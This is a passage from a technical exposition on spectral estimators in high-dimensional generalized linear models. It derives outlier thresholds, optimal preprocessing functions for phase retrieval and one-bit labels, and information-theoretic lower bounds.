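$$\varphi(\lambda)=\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{Tz^2}{\lambda-T}\Big],\qquad \psi(\lambda)=\lambda\Big(\frac1\delta+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{T}{\lambda-T}\Big]\Big).$$

The noise equation becomes $\ell=\psi(\lambda)$, and the condition for an outlier becomes $\ell=\varphi(\lambda)$. Here $\lambda$ is a parameter larger than every weight, not an eigenvalue. The corresponding position on the eigenvalue axis is $\psi(\lambda)$.

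The two functions have simple shapes, which are easiest to see in the form

$$\psi(\lambda)=\mathbb E[T]+\frac\lambda\delta+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{T^2}{\lambda-T}\Big],\qquad \varphi(\lambda)=\mathbb E[Tz^2]+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{T^2z^2}{\lambda-T}\Big].$$

The function $\varphi$ is decreasing, while $\psi$ is convex with a minimum at $\bar\lambda$. As $\ell$ decreases from infinity to the upper edge of the bulk, $\psi(\bar\lambda)$, $\lambda$ decreases too. The two curves cross to the right of $\bar\lambda$ exactly when $\varphi(\bar\lambda)>\psi(\bar\lambda)$. In that case, $D$ has an outlier at the common value $\varphi(\lambda)=\psi(\lambda)$ where the curves cross. Otherwise, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk.

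The overlap takes one more step. An eigenvector with component 1 along the signal has perpendicular part $Rq$, whose squared length $q^\top R^2q$ is minus the derivative of $q^\top Rq$ with respect to $\ell$. In the limit this is $-\varphi'(\lambda)/\psi'(\lambda)$, so

$$\text{overlap}^2\;\to\;\frac{1}{1-\varphi'(\lambda)/\psi'(\lambda)}=\frac{\psi'(\lambda)}{\psi'(\lambda)-\varphi'(\lambda)} .$$

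At the transition the crossing lies at $\bar\lambda$, where $\psi'$ is zero, and the overlap grows continuously from zero.

As a check, let $T=1$ for every label. Then $\psi'(\lambda)=1/\delta-1/(\lambda-1)^2$, so $\bar\lambda=1+\sqrt\delta$ and

$$\psi(\bar\lambda)=(1+\sqrt\delta)\Big(\frac1\delta+\frac1{\sqrt\delta}\Big)=\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt\delta}\Big)^2,$$

which is the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Here $\varphi(\bar\lambda)=1+1/\sqrt\delta$ is smaller, so there is no outlier, as there should not be when the matrix ignores the labels.

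Lu and Li proved the result by a different route, which turns the problem into a family of ordinary spiked models. For each number $\mu>0$ they consider the matrix $P+\mu qq^\top$. It equals $\frac1n\mathcal U M\mathcal U^\top$, where the columns of $\mathcal U$ are the vectors $u_i$ and

$$M=\operatorname{diag}(T_1,\dots,T_n)+\frac\mu n\,vv^\top,\qquad v_i=T_iz_i .$$

$M$ now contains all the dependence on the signal coordinate, and it is independent of $\mathcal U$. Except for one isolated eigenvalue, the eigenvalues of $M$ follow the distribution of the weights, so an existing theorem on spiked covariance matrices gives the largest eigenvalue for each $\mu$. A fixed-point equation then determines which $\mu$ corresponds to $D$.

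Their theorem requires enough of the weights to lie near the maximum weight, which guarantees that $\bar\lambda$ exists and that the curves cross. This condition holds, for example, if the weights equal their maximum with positive probability. In simulations of logistic regression and phase retrieval with 4096 dimensions and 16 repetitions, the overlaps closely matched the predictions. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) later applied the theorem to the Hessian of a training loss, which has the same form as $D$ up to a multiple of the identity.

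The eigenvalue gap also affects how long the estimate takes to compute. The usual method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the matrix. It converges quickly when the largest eigenvalue is well separated from the second. Below the threshold, the gap closes as the dimension grows, so power iteration converges slowly, and the resulting vector is no use for estimating the signal.

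### Signal against noise

The condition for an outlier becomes much easier to read after a change of variable. Define a new weight for each sample,

$$U=\frac{T(y)}{\bar\lambda-T(y)} .$$

Because $\psi'(\lambda)=1/\delta-\mathbb E[T^2/(\lambda-T)^2]$, the equation that fixes $\bar\lambda$ is

$$\mathbb E[U^2]=\frac1\delta .$$

Dividing $\varphi(\bar\lambda)>\psi(\bar\lambda)$ by $\bar\lambda$ gives $\mathbb E[Uz^2]>1/\delta+\mathbb E[U]$, or

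$$\mathbb E\big[U(z^2-1)\big]>\frac1\delta .$$

Mondelli and Montanari work with the condition in this form, after rescaling $D$ so that $\bar\lambda=1$. Together, the two lines imply that an outlier exists when $\mathbb E[U(z^2-1)]$ exceeds $\mathbb E[U^2]$. The first quantity measures how well the weights pick out inputs with a large component along the signal, and the second measures the noise the weights add. Shuffled labels make the first quantity zero, so they produce no outlier at any sample ratio.

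The largest weights have more influence in $U$ than in $T$ because the denominator $\bar\lambda-T$ is smallest for them. The threshold therefore depends on the whole joint distribution of $T(y)$ and $z^2$, not just on the two expectations that determine the mean of $D$. When samples are plentiful, $\bar\lambda$ is large and $U$ is nearly proportional to $T$. The condition then reduces to $\mathbb E[T(y)(z^2-1)]>0$, which means that the expected matrix has a spike along the signal.

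### A one-bit label

Suppose that each label records only whether the projection is large: $y=1$ if $|z|>1$ and $y=0$ otherwise. Let $T(y)=y$, so that $D$ uses only the samples with label 1. These are a fraction $p=0.317$ of the total, and integrating the normal density gives

$$s=\mathbb E\big[y\,(z^2-1)\big]=0.484 .$$

The variable $U$ has one value on the kept samples and is zero on the rest. The equation $\mathbb E[U^2]=1/\delta$ makes that value $1/\sqrt{p\delta}$. An outlier therefore exists when $s/\sqrt{p\delta}>1/\delta$, or

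$$\delta>\frac{p}{s^2}\approx1.35 .$$

For one-bit weights we can confirm this with the spiked covariance model. Up to the factor $p$, the matrix $D$ is the sample covariance matrix of the kept inputs. Their variance is 2.53 along the signal and 1 in every other direction, so the spike has strength 1.53. The kept inputs are not Gaussian along the signal, but the derivation of the BBP transition still applies because it used only the mean square of that coordinate. The transition therefore occurs at $1/1.53^2\approx0.43$ kept samples per dimension. Since we keep 31.7% of the samples, this corresponds to 1.35 samples per dimension in total.

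Lu and Li give closed formulas for all one-bit weights. In this example, the bulk ends at $(\sqrt p+1/\sqrt\delta)^2$. Above the threshold, the outlier is at $(p+s)\big(1+1/(\delta s)\big)$, and the squared overlap is $(\delta-p/s^2)/(\delta+1/s)$.

| Sample ratio $\delta$ | Bulk edge | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.444 | 2.444 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.614 | 1.629 | 0.16 |
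| 4 | 1.131 | 1.215 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.967 | 0.72 |

With unlimited samples per dimension, the bulk would shrink to the point 0.317 and the outlier would converge to 0.801, which are the two eigenvalues of the expected matrix.

In phase retrieval we observe $y=z^2$ and can choose the cutoff, giving weight 1 to labels above it and 0 to the others. A cutoff of 1 reproduces the threshold of 1.35. The formula gives a threshold of 1.04 for a cutoff of 1.5, the value in Lu and Li's simulations, and 0.87 for a cutoff of 2.7. Raising the cutoff further increases the threshold again, because the kept inputs are more stretched but too few.

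The examples so far have a single threshold, but Lu and Li construct a channel with three. Its labels equal 1 when $|z|$ is in a narrow interval around 4.9, which happens about once in a million samples, and 0.48 when $|z|$ is in an even narrower interval around 0.9, which happens about once in six thousand. All other labels are zero. With $T(y)=y$, recovery begins at about 3,600 samples per dimension, stops at about 9,600 and resumes at about 209,000.

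The interruption occurs because $U$ changes as samples are added. When recovery first begins, $\bar\lambda$ is only slightly above 1, so $U$ is about sixteen times as large for the rare, highly informative inputs as for the common ones. More samples raise $\bar\lambda$, which gives the common inputs more relative weight. Their squared projections are below 1, so they reduce the spread along the signal, and they also add noise. In the middle range of sample sizes, discarding data could restore recovery. The numbers in this example are far from practical, and Lu and Li report a single transition in most of the models they studied.

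### Why large labels need truncation

Each formula above requires $\lambda$ to exceed every weight, so $T$ must be bounded above. The obvious choice in phase retrieval, $T(y)=y$, violates this.

To see what goes wrong, consider the sample with the largest label, $y_{\max}$. Its input has squared length close to $d$. In the direction of this input, the spread that $D$ records is about

$$\frac{y_{\max}\,d}{n}+1=\frac{y_{\max}}{\delta}+1,$$

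where the 1 comes from all the other samples. Along the signal the spread is $\mathbb E[z^4]=3$. With 1000 samples in 1000 dimensions, the largest label is typically around 11, so a single input produces a spread of about 12. The top eigenvector then leans towards the few inputs with the largest labels. These have slightly larger projections on the signal than most, but in high dimension they are still almost perpendicular to it.

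The largest of the squares of $n$ standard normal variables grows like $2\log n$. At a fixed sample ratio, the contribution of the largest label therefore eventually dominates as $n$ grows. Keeping that contribution below a constant takes on the order of $d\log d$ samples.

The early guarantees include logarithmic factors of this kind. In *Phase Retrieval using Alternating Minimization*, Netrapalli, Jain and Sanghavi (2013) introduced the spectral estimate as a starting point for a classical algorithm that alternates between guessing the missing signs or phases and solving the resulting linear equations. In their experiments, the spectral start required half as many measurements as a random start. They used $T(y)=y$ and proved that on the order of $d\log^3d$ samples are enough. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues then reduced this to $d\log d$ in their analysis of Wirtinger flow, which refines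 the spectral estimate by a form of gradient descent.

Chen and Candès (2015), in *Solving Random Quadratic Systems of Equations*, removed the last logarithmic factor by leaving out the samples with the largest labels. With this truncation and a similar one in the gradient steps, a constant times $d$ samples is enough for exact recovery. They stress that the improvement comes from the change in the algorithm, not from a sharper analysis.

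They also tried both versions on a photograph of $320\times1280$ pixels, with twelve simulated diffraction patterns for each colour. Without truncation, the spectral estimate had a relative error of 1.409, barely better than the $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ of a vector with the right length but perpendicular to the true image. Truncation reduced the error to 0.477, and fifty gradient steps then lowered it to about $2\times10^{-5}$.

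Truncation helps less as the amount of data grows. In simulations from *Solving Systems of Random Quadratic Equations via Truncated Amplitude Flow* (2016), with 1000 dimensions and noiseless Gaussian data, the truncated and untruncated versions performed similarly from about 14 measurements per dimension. This fits the estimate above, since with 14,000 samples the largest label is typically around 16 and produces a spread of about 2.1, which is below the spread of 3 along the signal.

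None of these guarantees came with a useful constant, because the proofs bounded the difference between $D$ and its expectation and then used the fact that a small change to a matrix can turn its top eigenvector only slightly. When $n$ is proportional to $d$, the difference is not small. In the one-bit example at $\delta=4$, the noise eigenvalues reach 1.131 instead of their expected value of 0.317. This error of 0.81 is larger than the height of the spike, 0.484, yet the squared overlap is still 0.44. The error falls below the spike height only at about nine samples per dimension, far above the true threshold of 1.35. Lu and Li instead computed the limit of the spectrum itself, and so obtained the exact threshold.

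### Weights of both signs

Lu and Li assumed that $T$ is never negative, mainly to simplify the proof, and expected the result to hold without this assumption. Mondelli and Montanari proved that it does. When the weights have both signs, the noise block $P$ is the difference of two weighted covariance matrices, so the theorem on spiked covariance matrices that Lu and Li used does not apply. Mondelli and Montanari replaced it with an argument from free probability, a theory of the spectra of sums and products of large random matrices. They had to find the limit of the largest eigenvalue as well as the limiting distribution of all the eigenvalues. The formulas for $\varphi$, $\psi$ and the overlap stay the same. For complex signals and inputs, $|z|^2$ replaces $z^2$.

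Negative weights lower the threshold. In the one-bit example, giving the samples with label 0 the weight $-1$ instead of 0 changes the matrix from $D$ to $2D-S$, where $S$ is the ordinary sample covariance matrix. The new matrix has expectation $2\,\mathbb E[D]-I$, which has the same eigenvectors as $\mathbb E[D]$ in the same order, so we would see no difference if we looked only at expectations. But solving $\mathbb E[U(z^2-1)]=\mathbb E[U^2]$ with the new weights gives a threshold of about 1.00 instead of 1.35.

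The improvement comes from the samples that the first version discarded. Their inputs have variance 0.29 along the signal and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With a negative weight, these samples subtract less along the signal than in other directions, which helps reveal the signal's direction. In phase retrieval, inputs with small labels also have reduced variance along the signal. Mondelli and Montanari show that no function $T$ without negative values can reach the threshold of $1/2$ there.

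## What is the lowest threshold a spectral method can reach?

The threshold of a spectral method depends on the preprocessing function $T$. In the one-bit example, changing a single weight from 0 to $-1$ lowered it from 1.35 to 1.00 samples per dimension. Mondelli and Montanari worked out, for any channel, how far the choice of $T$ can lower it. The answer depends on the channel only through the function

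$$m(y)=\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]-1 .$$

which measures how much the cloud of inputs with label $y$ stretches along the signal. A negative value means that the cloud is narrower there. The optimal spectral threshold is

$$\frac1{\delta_{\text{alg}}}=\mathbb E\big[m(y)^2\big].$$

For every $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$, an explicit $T$ gives weak recovery, but no $T$ does when $\delta\le\delta_{\text{alg}}$. The bottom eigenvector also fails when $\delta\le\delta_{\text{alg}}$, since the bottom eigenvector for $T$ is the top one for $-T$. *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (2025) extends the theorem to labels that depend on several directions.

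### The proof

An outlier exists when the rescaled weight $U=T/(\bar\lambda-T)$ satisfies two conditions. Since $U$ depends only on the label, we can replace $z^2-1$ by its conditional mean $m$ and write them as

$$\mathbb E[U^2]=\frac1\delta,\qquad \mathbb E[U\,m]>\frac1\delta .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the second expectation can be when the first one is fixed:

$$\mathbb E[U\,m]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[U^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[m^2]}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta\,\delta_{\text{alg}}}} .$$

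If there is an outlier, the right-hand side must exceed $1/\delta$, so $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$. Therefore, no function works at or below $\delta_{\text{alg}}$.

Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires $U$ to be a positive multiple of $m$, and the first condition fixes the multiple:

$$U=c\,m,\qquad c=\sqrt{\delta_{\text{alg}}/\delta}.$$

Multiplying $T$ by a positive constant does not change the eigenvectors, so we may set $\bar\lambda=1$. Solving $U=T/(1-T)$ for $T$ then gives the optimal preprocessing function

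$$T(y)=\frac{c\,m(y)}{1+c\,m(y)} .$$

It reaches the upper bound on $\mathbb E[U\,m]$, so it works for every $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$. It is also bounded, as the eigenvalue formulas require. Since $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$ is nonnegative, $m$ is at least $-1$, and the denominator is at least $1-c>0$. For some channels, Mondelli and Montanari must cap the largest weights to apply the formulas, and then show that removing the cap makes no difference.

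The same calculation shows how much a poor choice of $T$ costs. Let

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb E[U\,m]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[U^2]\,\mathbb E[m^2]}}$$

be the cosine similarity between $U$ and $m$. The condition for an outlier becomes $\rho>0$ and $\rho^2\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$. If $\rho=0.9$ at the transition, for example, the threshold is $1/0.81\approx1.23$ times the optimal one. Small errors in the shape of $U$ are cheap, because $1-\rho^2$ is quadratic in the angle between $U$ and $m$.

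### What the threshold measures

The mean of $m$ is zero, so $\mathbb E[m^2]$ is the variance of $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$. This is the part of the variance of $z^2$ that the label explains. The total variance of $z^2$ is 2, so if the label explains a fraction $R^2$ of it,

$$\delta_{\text{alg}}=\frac{1}{2R^2}.$$

No channel can therefore have a spectral threshold below $1/2$, and only a label that determines $|z|$ reaches this value.

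| Label | $m(y)$ | $R^2$ | $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=z^2$ | $y-1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $y=z$ | $y^2-1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $y=1$ if $\lvert z\rvert>1$, else 0 | 1.53 if $y=1$; $-0.71$ if $y=0$ | 0.54 | 0.925 |
| $y=\max(z,0)$ | $y^2-1$ if $y>0$; 0 if $y=0$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $y=\mathrm{sign}(z)$ | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The threshold concerns only second moments. It matters most for even channels, since a weighted average of the inputs achieves weak recovery at every $\delta>0$ for the other labels in the table. A few even channels have an infinite $\delta_{\text{alg}}$.

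### Phase retrieval

For $y=z^2$, the label determines $z^2$, so $m(y)=y-1$ and

$$\mathbb E[m^2]=\mathbb E[z^4]-2\,\mathbb E[z^2]+1=3-2+1=2 .$$

The threshold is $\delta_{\text{alg}}=1/2$. With $c=1/\sqrt{2\delta}$, the optimal function is

$$T(y)=\frac{y-1}{y+\sqrt{2\delta}-1}.$$

We can check directly that it works. Since $U=(y-1)/\sqrt{2\delta}$, we get $\mathbb E[U^2]=2/(2\delta)=1/\delta$, as required, and $\mathbb E[U(y-1)]=2/\sqrt{2\delta}=\sqrt{2/\delta}$. This exceeds $1/\delta$ exactly when $\delta>1/2$.

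The function is zero at $y=1$, the average label. It approaches 1 for large labels, so it needs no separate truncation.

For complex signals and inputs, $|z|^2$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Its variance is 1 instead of 2, because it is the average of two independent squared real normal variables. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the threshold doubles to 1 and the optimal function becomes $(y-1)/(y+\sqrt\delta-1)$. The general lower bound doubles too. *Optimal Spectral Initialization for Signal Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (Luo, Alghamdi and Lu, 2018) proves that no complex channel whose labels depend only on $|z|$ has a spectral threshold below 1.

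Noise raises the threshold because the label then explains less of the variance. Suppose that we add Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ to each complex measurement. Given the label, $|z|^2$ is then uncertain, with a variance of about $\sigma^2$. The explained variance falls from 1 to about $1-\sigma^2$, and its reciprocal is the threshold that Mondelli and Montanari prove:

$$\delta_{\text{alg}}=1+\sigma^2+o(\sigma^2).$$

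In the real case, the same reasoning gives $1/2+\sigma^2/4$ to leading order.

Luo and colleagues also treat photon counting, where the label is a Poisson variable with mean $\kappa|z|^2$. The threshold is exactly $1+1/\kappa$, which is 1.2 for an average of five photons per measurement and 2 for an average of one.

### Why small labels get large negative weights

The optimal function gives small labels large negative weights, whereas earlier methods gave them weights close to or equal to zero. At $\delta=1$, it gives a label of 4 the weight 0.68 and a label of 0 the weight $-2.4$. At $\delta=0.51$, just above the threshold, these weights are 0.75 and $-100$.

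To see what a negative weight does, recall that the top eigenvector is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes

$$v^\top Dv=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nT(y_i)\,\langle v,x_i\rangle^2 .$$

A large negative weight on an input greatly lowers this sum unless $v$ is nearly perpendicular to that input. In phase retrieval, such a weight suits a sample with a label near zero, because $\langle w,x_i\rangle^2=y_i$ then means the signal is nearly perpendicular to $x_i$. A label of exactly zero would give a linear equation for the signal, $\langle w,x_i\rangle=0$, with no sign ambiguity.

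The weight has to be so large because its effect saturates. As $T$ goes to minus infinity, $U=T/(1-T)$ only falls to $-1$. Once the eigenvector is perpendicular to an input, making that input's weight more negative changes nothing. The optimal $U$ at label 0 is $-c$, which approaches $-1$ near the threshold, so $T$ diverges there.

The formula for the threshold implies that inputs almost perpendicular to the signal are informative. A sample contributes $m(y)^2$ to $\mathbb E[m^2]$, which is 1 for labels of both 0 and 2. Samples with labels near 1 contribute almost nothing, and the optimal function gives them weights near zero. Mondelli and Montanari suggest instead that the almost perpendicular inputs are uninformative and that the negative weights penalize them.

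Labels below 1 contribute 0.40 of the total $\mathbb E[m^2]=2$, and labels above 1 contribute the other 1.60. If $T$ cannot be negative, neither can $U$, and the best choice is to make $U$ proportional to the positive part of $m$. This raises the threshold from 0.5 to $1/1.60\approx0.62$. For complex signals, the same restriction raises the threshold from 1 to $e/2\approx1.36$.

Some theorems about what happens after the spectral step still assume that $T$ is nonnegative. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, make this assumption when they derive equations for the exact path of gradient descent from a spectral starting point, and they cite work that relaxes such conditions.

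Mondelli and Montanari tested the optimal function in simulations of noiseless phase retrieval with 4096 dimensions and 40 repetitions. They fixed its parameter at a value just above the threshold of the complex model instead of adjusting it for each sample ratio. The function gave weak recovery at sample ratios very close to 1 for complex signals and to $1/2$ for real ones. Replacing its negative values with zero made the results clearly worse.

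They also tried their function on a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, using simulated diffraction patterns instead of Gaussian inputs. It gave weak recovery from three measurements per pixel, while Chen and Candès's truncated method needed six. A good estimate of the image took four measurements per pixel with their function and twelve with the truncated method. The Gaussian formulas predicted the new method's overlap well, except at two measurements per pixel.

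Large negative weights give the matrix large negative eigenvalues, which are a problem for power iteration because it converges to the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. Adding a multiple of the identity to the matrix fixes this but slows convergence. For the photograph, Mondelli and Montanari cut off the weights at $-40$ and added 100 times the identity.

### One-bit labels and cutoffs

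Let us return to the label that is 1 when $|z|>1$ and 0 otherwise. A fraction $p=0.317$ of the labels equal 1, and $s=\mathbb E[y(z^2-1)]=0.484$. Since $m$ averages to zero, its two values are $s/p=1.53$ and $-s/(1-p)=-0.71$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[m^2]=\frac{s^2}{p}+\frac{s^2}{1-p}=\frac{s^2}{p(1-p)}=1.08,\qquad \delta_{\text{alg}}=\frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}\approx0.925 .$$

Keeping only the samples with label 1 gave a threshold of $p/s^2\approx1.35$. Including the samples with label 0 multiplies this threshold by $1-p=0.683$. Each of them is less informative than a sample with label 1, but there are about twice as many.

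In phase retrieval, the label can take many values, so using only a cutoff discards more of the information. With weights 0 and 1, the best cutoff, $|z|\approx1.65$, gave a threshold of 0.87. With the best weights on both sides of the cutoff, the threshold is $p(1-p)/s^2$, which has a minimum of 0.77 at $|z|\approx1.48$. The remaining difference between 0.77 and the optimal 0.5 comes from recording only whether $|z|$ is above the cutoff. For complex signals, the best cutoff with weights 0 and 1 is $y=2$, which gives a threshold of $e^2/4\approx1.85$, compared with the optimal value of 1.

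### The lowest threshold and the largest overlap

The function $cm/(1+cm)$ gives a positive overlap wherever any function can, but its overlap may not be the largest possible. At a given $\delta$, it maximizes $\mathbb E[U\,m]$, while the overlap depends on a different combination of expectations. Mondelli and Montanari pointed out that a different function might be best for a given overlap, and Luo and colleagues solved the problem of finding the best one.

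Their solution again uses Cauchy–Schwarz. Let $\lambda$ be the point where the curves $\varphi$ and $\psi$ cross, and let $V=T/(\lambda-T)$. The crossing condition and the overlap formula become

$$\mathbb E[V\,m]=\frac1\delta,\qquad \text{overlap}^2\to\frac1{1+\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\mathbb E[V^2z^2]}{1/\delta-\mathbb E[V^2]} .$$

We want the smallest possible $\beta$. Since $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]=1+m$, the definition of $\beta$ is equivalent to

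$$\mathbb E\Big[V^2\Big(1+\frac{1+m}{\beta}\Big)\Big]=\frac1\delta .$$

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to $\mathbb E[V\,m]$, with the bracket as a weight, gives

$$\frac1{\delta^2}=\mathbb E[V\,m]^2\le\frac1\delta\,f(\beta),\qquad f(\beta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{m^2}{1+(1+m)/\beta}\right].$$

So $f(\beta)$ must be at least $1/\delta$. As $\beta$ goes from 0 to infinity, $f$ increases from 0 to $\mathbb E[m^2]=1/\delta_{\text{alg}}$. The equation $f(\beta)=1/\delta$ therefore has a solution exactly when $\delta>\delta_{\text{alg}}$, and this solution gives the largest overlap that any $T$ can achieve.

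Equality holds for $V=m/\big(1+(1+m)/\beta\big)$. If we set $\lambda=1$ and convert back to $T=V/(1+V)$, we get

$$T(y)=\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{m(y)}{1+m(y)} .$$

The sample ratio affects only the constant factor in front, which has no effect on the eigenvectors. We can drop it and use

$$T^*(y)=\frac{m(y)}{1+m(y)}=1-\frac1{\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]} .$$

This function maximizes the overlap at every sample ratio, so it also has the lowest threshold. It is the limit of Mondelli and Montanari's function as $\delta$ decreases to $\delta_{\text{alg}}$. Mondelli and colleagues note that the best weights for averaging the inputs, $\mathbb E[z\mid y]$, also do not depend on the sample ratio.

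For the one-bit label, only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the following table fixes the weight of label 1 at 1 and varies the other.

| Weight of label 0 | Threshold | Squared overlap at $\delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| $-1$ | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| $-1.83$ | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| $-4.03$ | 0.925 | 0.47 |

The third row is Mondelli and Montanari's function for $\delta=2$. Its threshold is 0.95 if we keep the weights fixed while changing the sample ratio. The last row is $T^*$, which has the lowest threshold and the largest overlap.

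The one condition is that $T^*$ must be bounded below, which requires $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$ to stay above some positive constant for all labels. The one-bit label satisfies this condition because its smaller conditional mean square is 0.29. Photon counts also satisfy it because their optimal function, $(y-\kappa)/(y+1)$, is never below $-\kappa$. In simulations with 4096 dimensions and $\kappa=5$, Luo and colleagues found that this function gave larger overlaps than Mondelli and Montanari's function at every sample ratio. It also did better than two simpler rules, one that discards large labels and one that keeps only them, even though the cutoffs of both rules were tuned at each ratio.

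Noiseless phase retrieval violates the condition because $T^*(y)=1-1/y$ goes to minus infinity as the label $y$ approaches zero. Luo and colleagues prove that no bounded function attains the largest overlap in this case, but they construct functions that come arbitrarily close. These functions satisfy $V\ge-1+\varepsilon$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the overlap is very close to the upper limit at all sample ratios. A smaller $\varepsilon$ improves it slightly but slows power iteration.

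The condition holds again with any amount of Gaussian noise. Luo and colleagues prove this for noisy complex measurements in which they replace negative values with zero. With noise, a label near zero no longer implies that the projection is near zero, so an extremely negative weight would be a mistake.

### What if the channel is unknown?

As Lu and Li stress, we can run the basic spectral method without a model of the channel, by choosing some bounded $T$ and computing the top eigenvector. If larger labels tend to go with larger values of $|z|$, any increasing $T$ will work once there are enough samples. If $T$ increases when it should decrease, or the reverse, no number of samples helps. For example, when labels decrease as $|z|$ grows, as in $y=1/(1+z^2)$, an increasing $T$ makes the signal the direction of least weighted variance, so the top eigenvector does not recover it.

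To use the optimal function, we need to know $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$ for every label. This requires less than knowing the full channel, but it still depends on details such as the noise level and the length of the signal, which need not be 1 in practice. These can sometimes be estimated from the labels. In phase retrieval, the mean label equals the squared length of the signal, so dividing all labels by their mean restores the normalization. For photon counts, the mean label estimates $\kappa$. *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes more generally that if the channel is known up to a fixed number of parameters, moment-based methods can estimate them consistently even when $n$ is only proportional to $d$.

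In complex phase retrieval with weak noise, Mondelli and Montanari use the noiseless function, with negative labels set to zero. They prove that for each $\delta>1$ it still works with noise up to some positive level, so there is no need to estimate $\sigma$. Close to the threshold, the maximum noise standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta-1}$.

The threshold for the one-bit label is also not very sensitive to the exact weight. The optimal weight for label 0 is $-4.03$, but any weight between $-1.8$ and $-10$ keeps the threshold within 3% of its minimum. A weight of zero raises the threshold by 46%. Getting the sign of $m$ right for each label therefore matters much more here than the exact size of the weights.

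If the form of the channel is completely unknown, we could estimate $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$ from the squared lengths of inputs with similar labels, but with $kd$ samples the error would stay at about $\sqrt{2/k}$ however large the dimension $d$ is. Given its label, an input has expected squared length $d-1+\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]$, so subtracting $d-1$ from the average squared length gives the estimate. The squared length of a single input fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2d}$, and averaging over $kd$ samples divides this by $\sqrt{kd}$.

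A better approach would have to learn the channel and the signal together. *Spectral Estimators for Structured Generalized Linear Models via Approximate Message Passing* (2023) studies inputs with correlated coordinates. It discusses a substitute for the optimal function, but this substitute does not reach the optimal threshold. The paper describes designing sample-efficient spectral estimators for unknown channels as an important open question.

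## Can any algorithm work with fewer samples?

The threshold $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ limits estimators that take an extreme eigenvector of a weighted covariance matrix, but other estimators might need fewer samples. With unlimited time, for example, we could try every direction on a fine grid and keep the one that best explains the labels. This search is infeasible because the number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$. A fast algorithm may therefore need more samples than the minimum that contains enough information to find the signal. Below the information-theoretic threshold $\delta_{\text{IT}}$, no estimator achieves weak recovery, even with unlimited time.

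### A limit for every estimator

Mondelli and Montanari bound $\delta_{\text{IT}}$ from below by comparing the data with a second data set in which the labels have the same distribution but no relation to the inputs. For a candidate direction $v$, the likelihood ratio

$$L_v=\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p(y_i\mid\langle v,x_i\rangle)}{p(y_i)}$$

measures how much better $v$ explains the labels than no direction at all. Let $L$ be the average of $L_v$ over all unit vectors. On the unrelated data, $L$ has mean 1, and its second moment measures how far the two kinds of data differ.

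Squaring the average gives a double average over two independent candidates $v$ and $v'$. If their inner product is $r$, each sample contributes the same factor,

$$f(r)=\int\frac{\mathbb E\big[p(y\mid z)\,p(y\mid z')\big]}{p(y)}\,dy,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are standard normal variables with correlation $r$. The inner product of two random unit vectors has a density proportional to $(1-r^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. Up to factors that do not grow exponentially, the second moment is therefore

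$$\mathbb E[L^2]\approx\int_{-1}^{1}e^{\,d\,F_\delta(r)}\,dr,\qquad F_\delta(r)=\delta\log f(r)+\tfrac12\log(1-r^2).$$

The first term of $F_\delta$ is positive because two similar candidates tend to predict similar labels, and the second is negative because similar pairs are exponentially rare. If the second term outweighs the first for every $r\ne0$, so that $F_\delta(r)<0$, then $\mathbb E[L^2]/n$ goes to zero. Mondelli and Montanari show that the entropy of the labels given the inputs then equals, to leading order, that of independent draws. The first $n$ samples therefore do not help predict the next label. An estimate with positive overlap would help, so no such estimate exists.

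To compare this bound with $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, we can expand $f$ in the normalized Hermite polynomials $h_k$, the orthogonal polynomials of the normal distribution. The first two are $h_1=z$ and $h_2=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and

$$f(r)=\sum_{k\ge0}r^k\;\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[h_k(z)\mid y]^2\big].$$

For even channels the odd terms vanish, and the coefficient of $r^2$ is $\mathbb E[m(y)^2]/2=1/(2\delta_{\text{alg}})$. Near zero,

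$$F_\delta(r)\approx\frac{r^2}{2}\Big(\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\text{alg}}}-1\Big).$$

The bound can therefore never exceed $\delta_{\text{alg}}$. It equals $\delta_{\text{alg}}$ if, up to that ratio, $F_\delta$ stays negative away from zero as well.

Phase retrieval is such a case. A noiseless label determines $z^2$, and with it every even Hermite polynomial, so each even coefficient is 1 and $f(r)=1/(1-r^2)$. This gives

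$$F_\delta(r)=\big(\tfrac12-\delta\big)\log(1-r^2),$$

which is negative for all $r\neq0$ exactly when $\delta<1/2$. So $\delta_{\text{IT}}=\delta_{\text{alg}}=1/2$, and no estimator can beat the best spectral method's threshold. (Mondelli and Montanari add a little noise and let it vanish after $n$ has gone to infinity.) The complex version has $1-\delta$ in place of $\tfrac12-\delta$, which gives 1 for both thresholds.

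For the one-bit label that records whether $|z|>1$, a numerical evaluation of $F_\delta$ also gives a bound equal to $\delta_{\text{alg}}$, which is 0.925.

### The exact information-theoretic threshold

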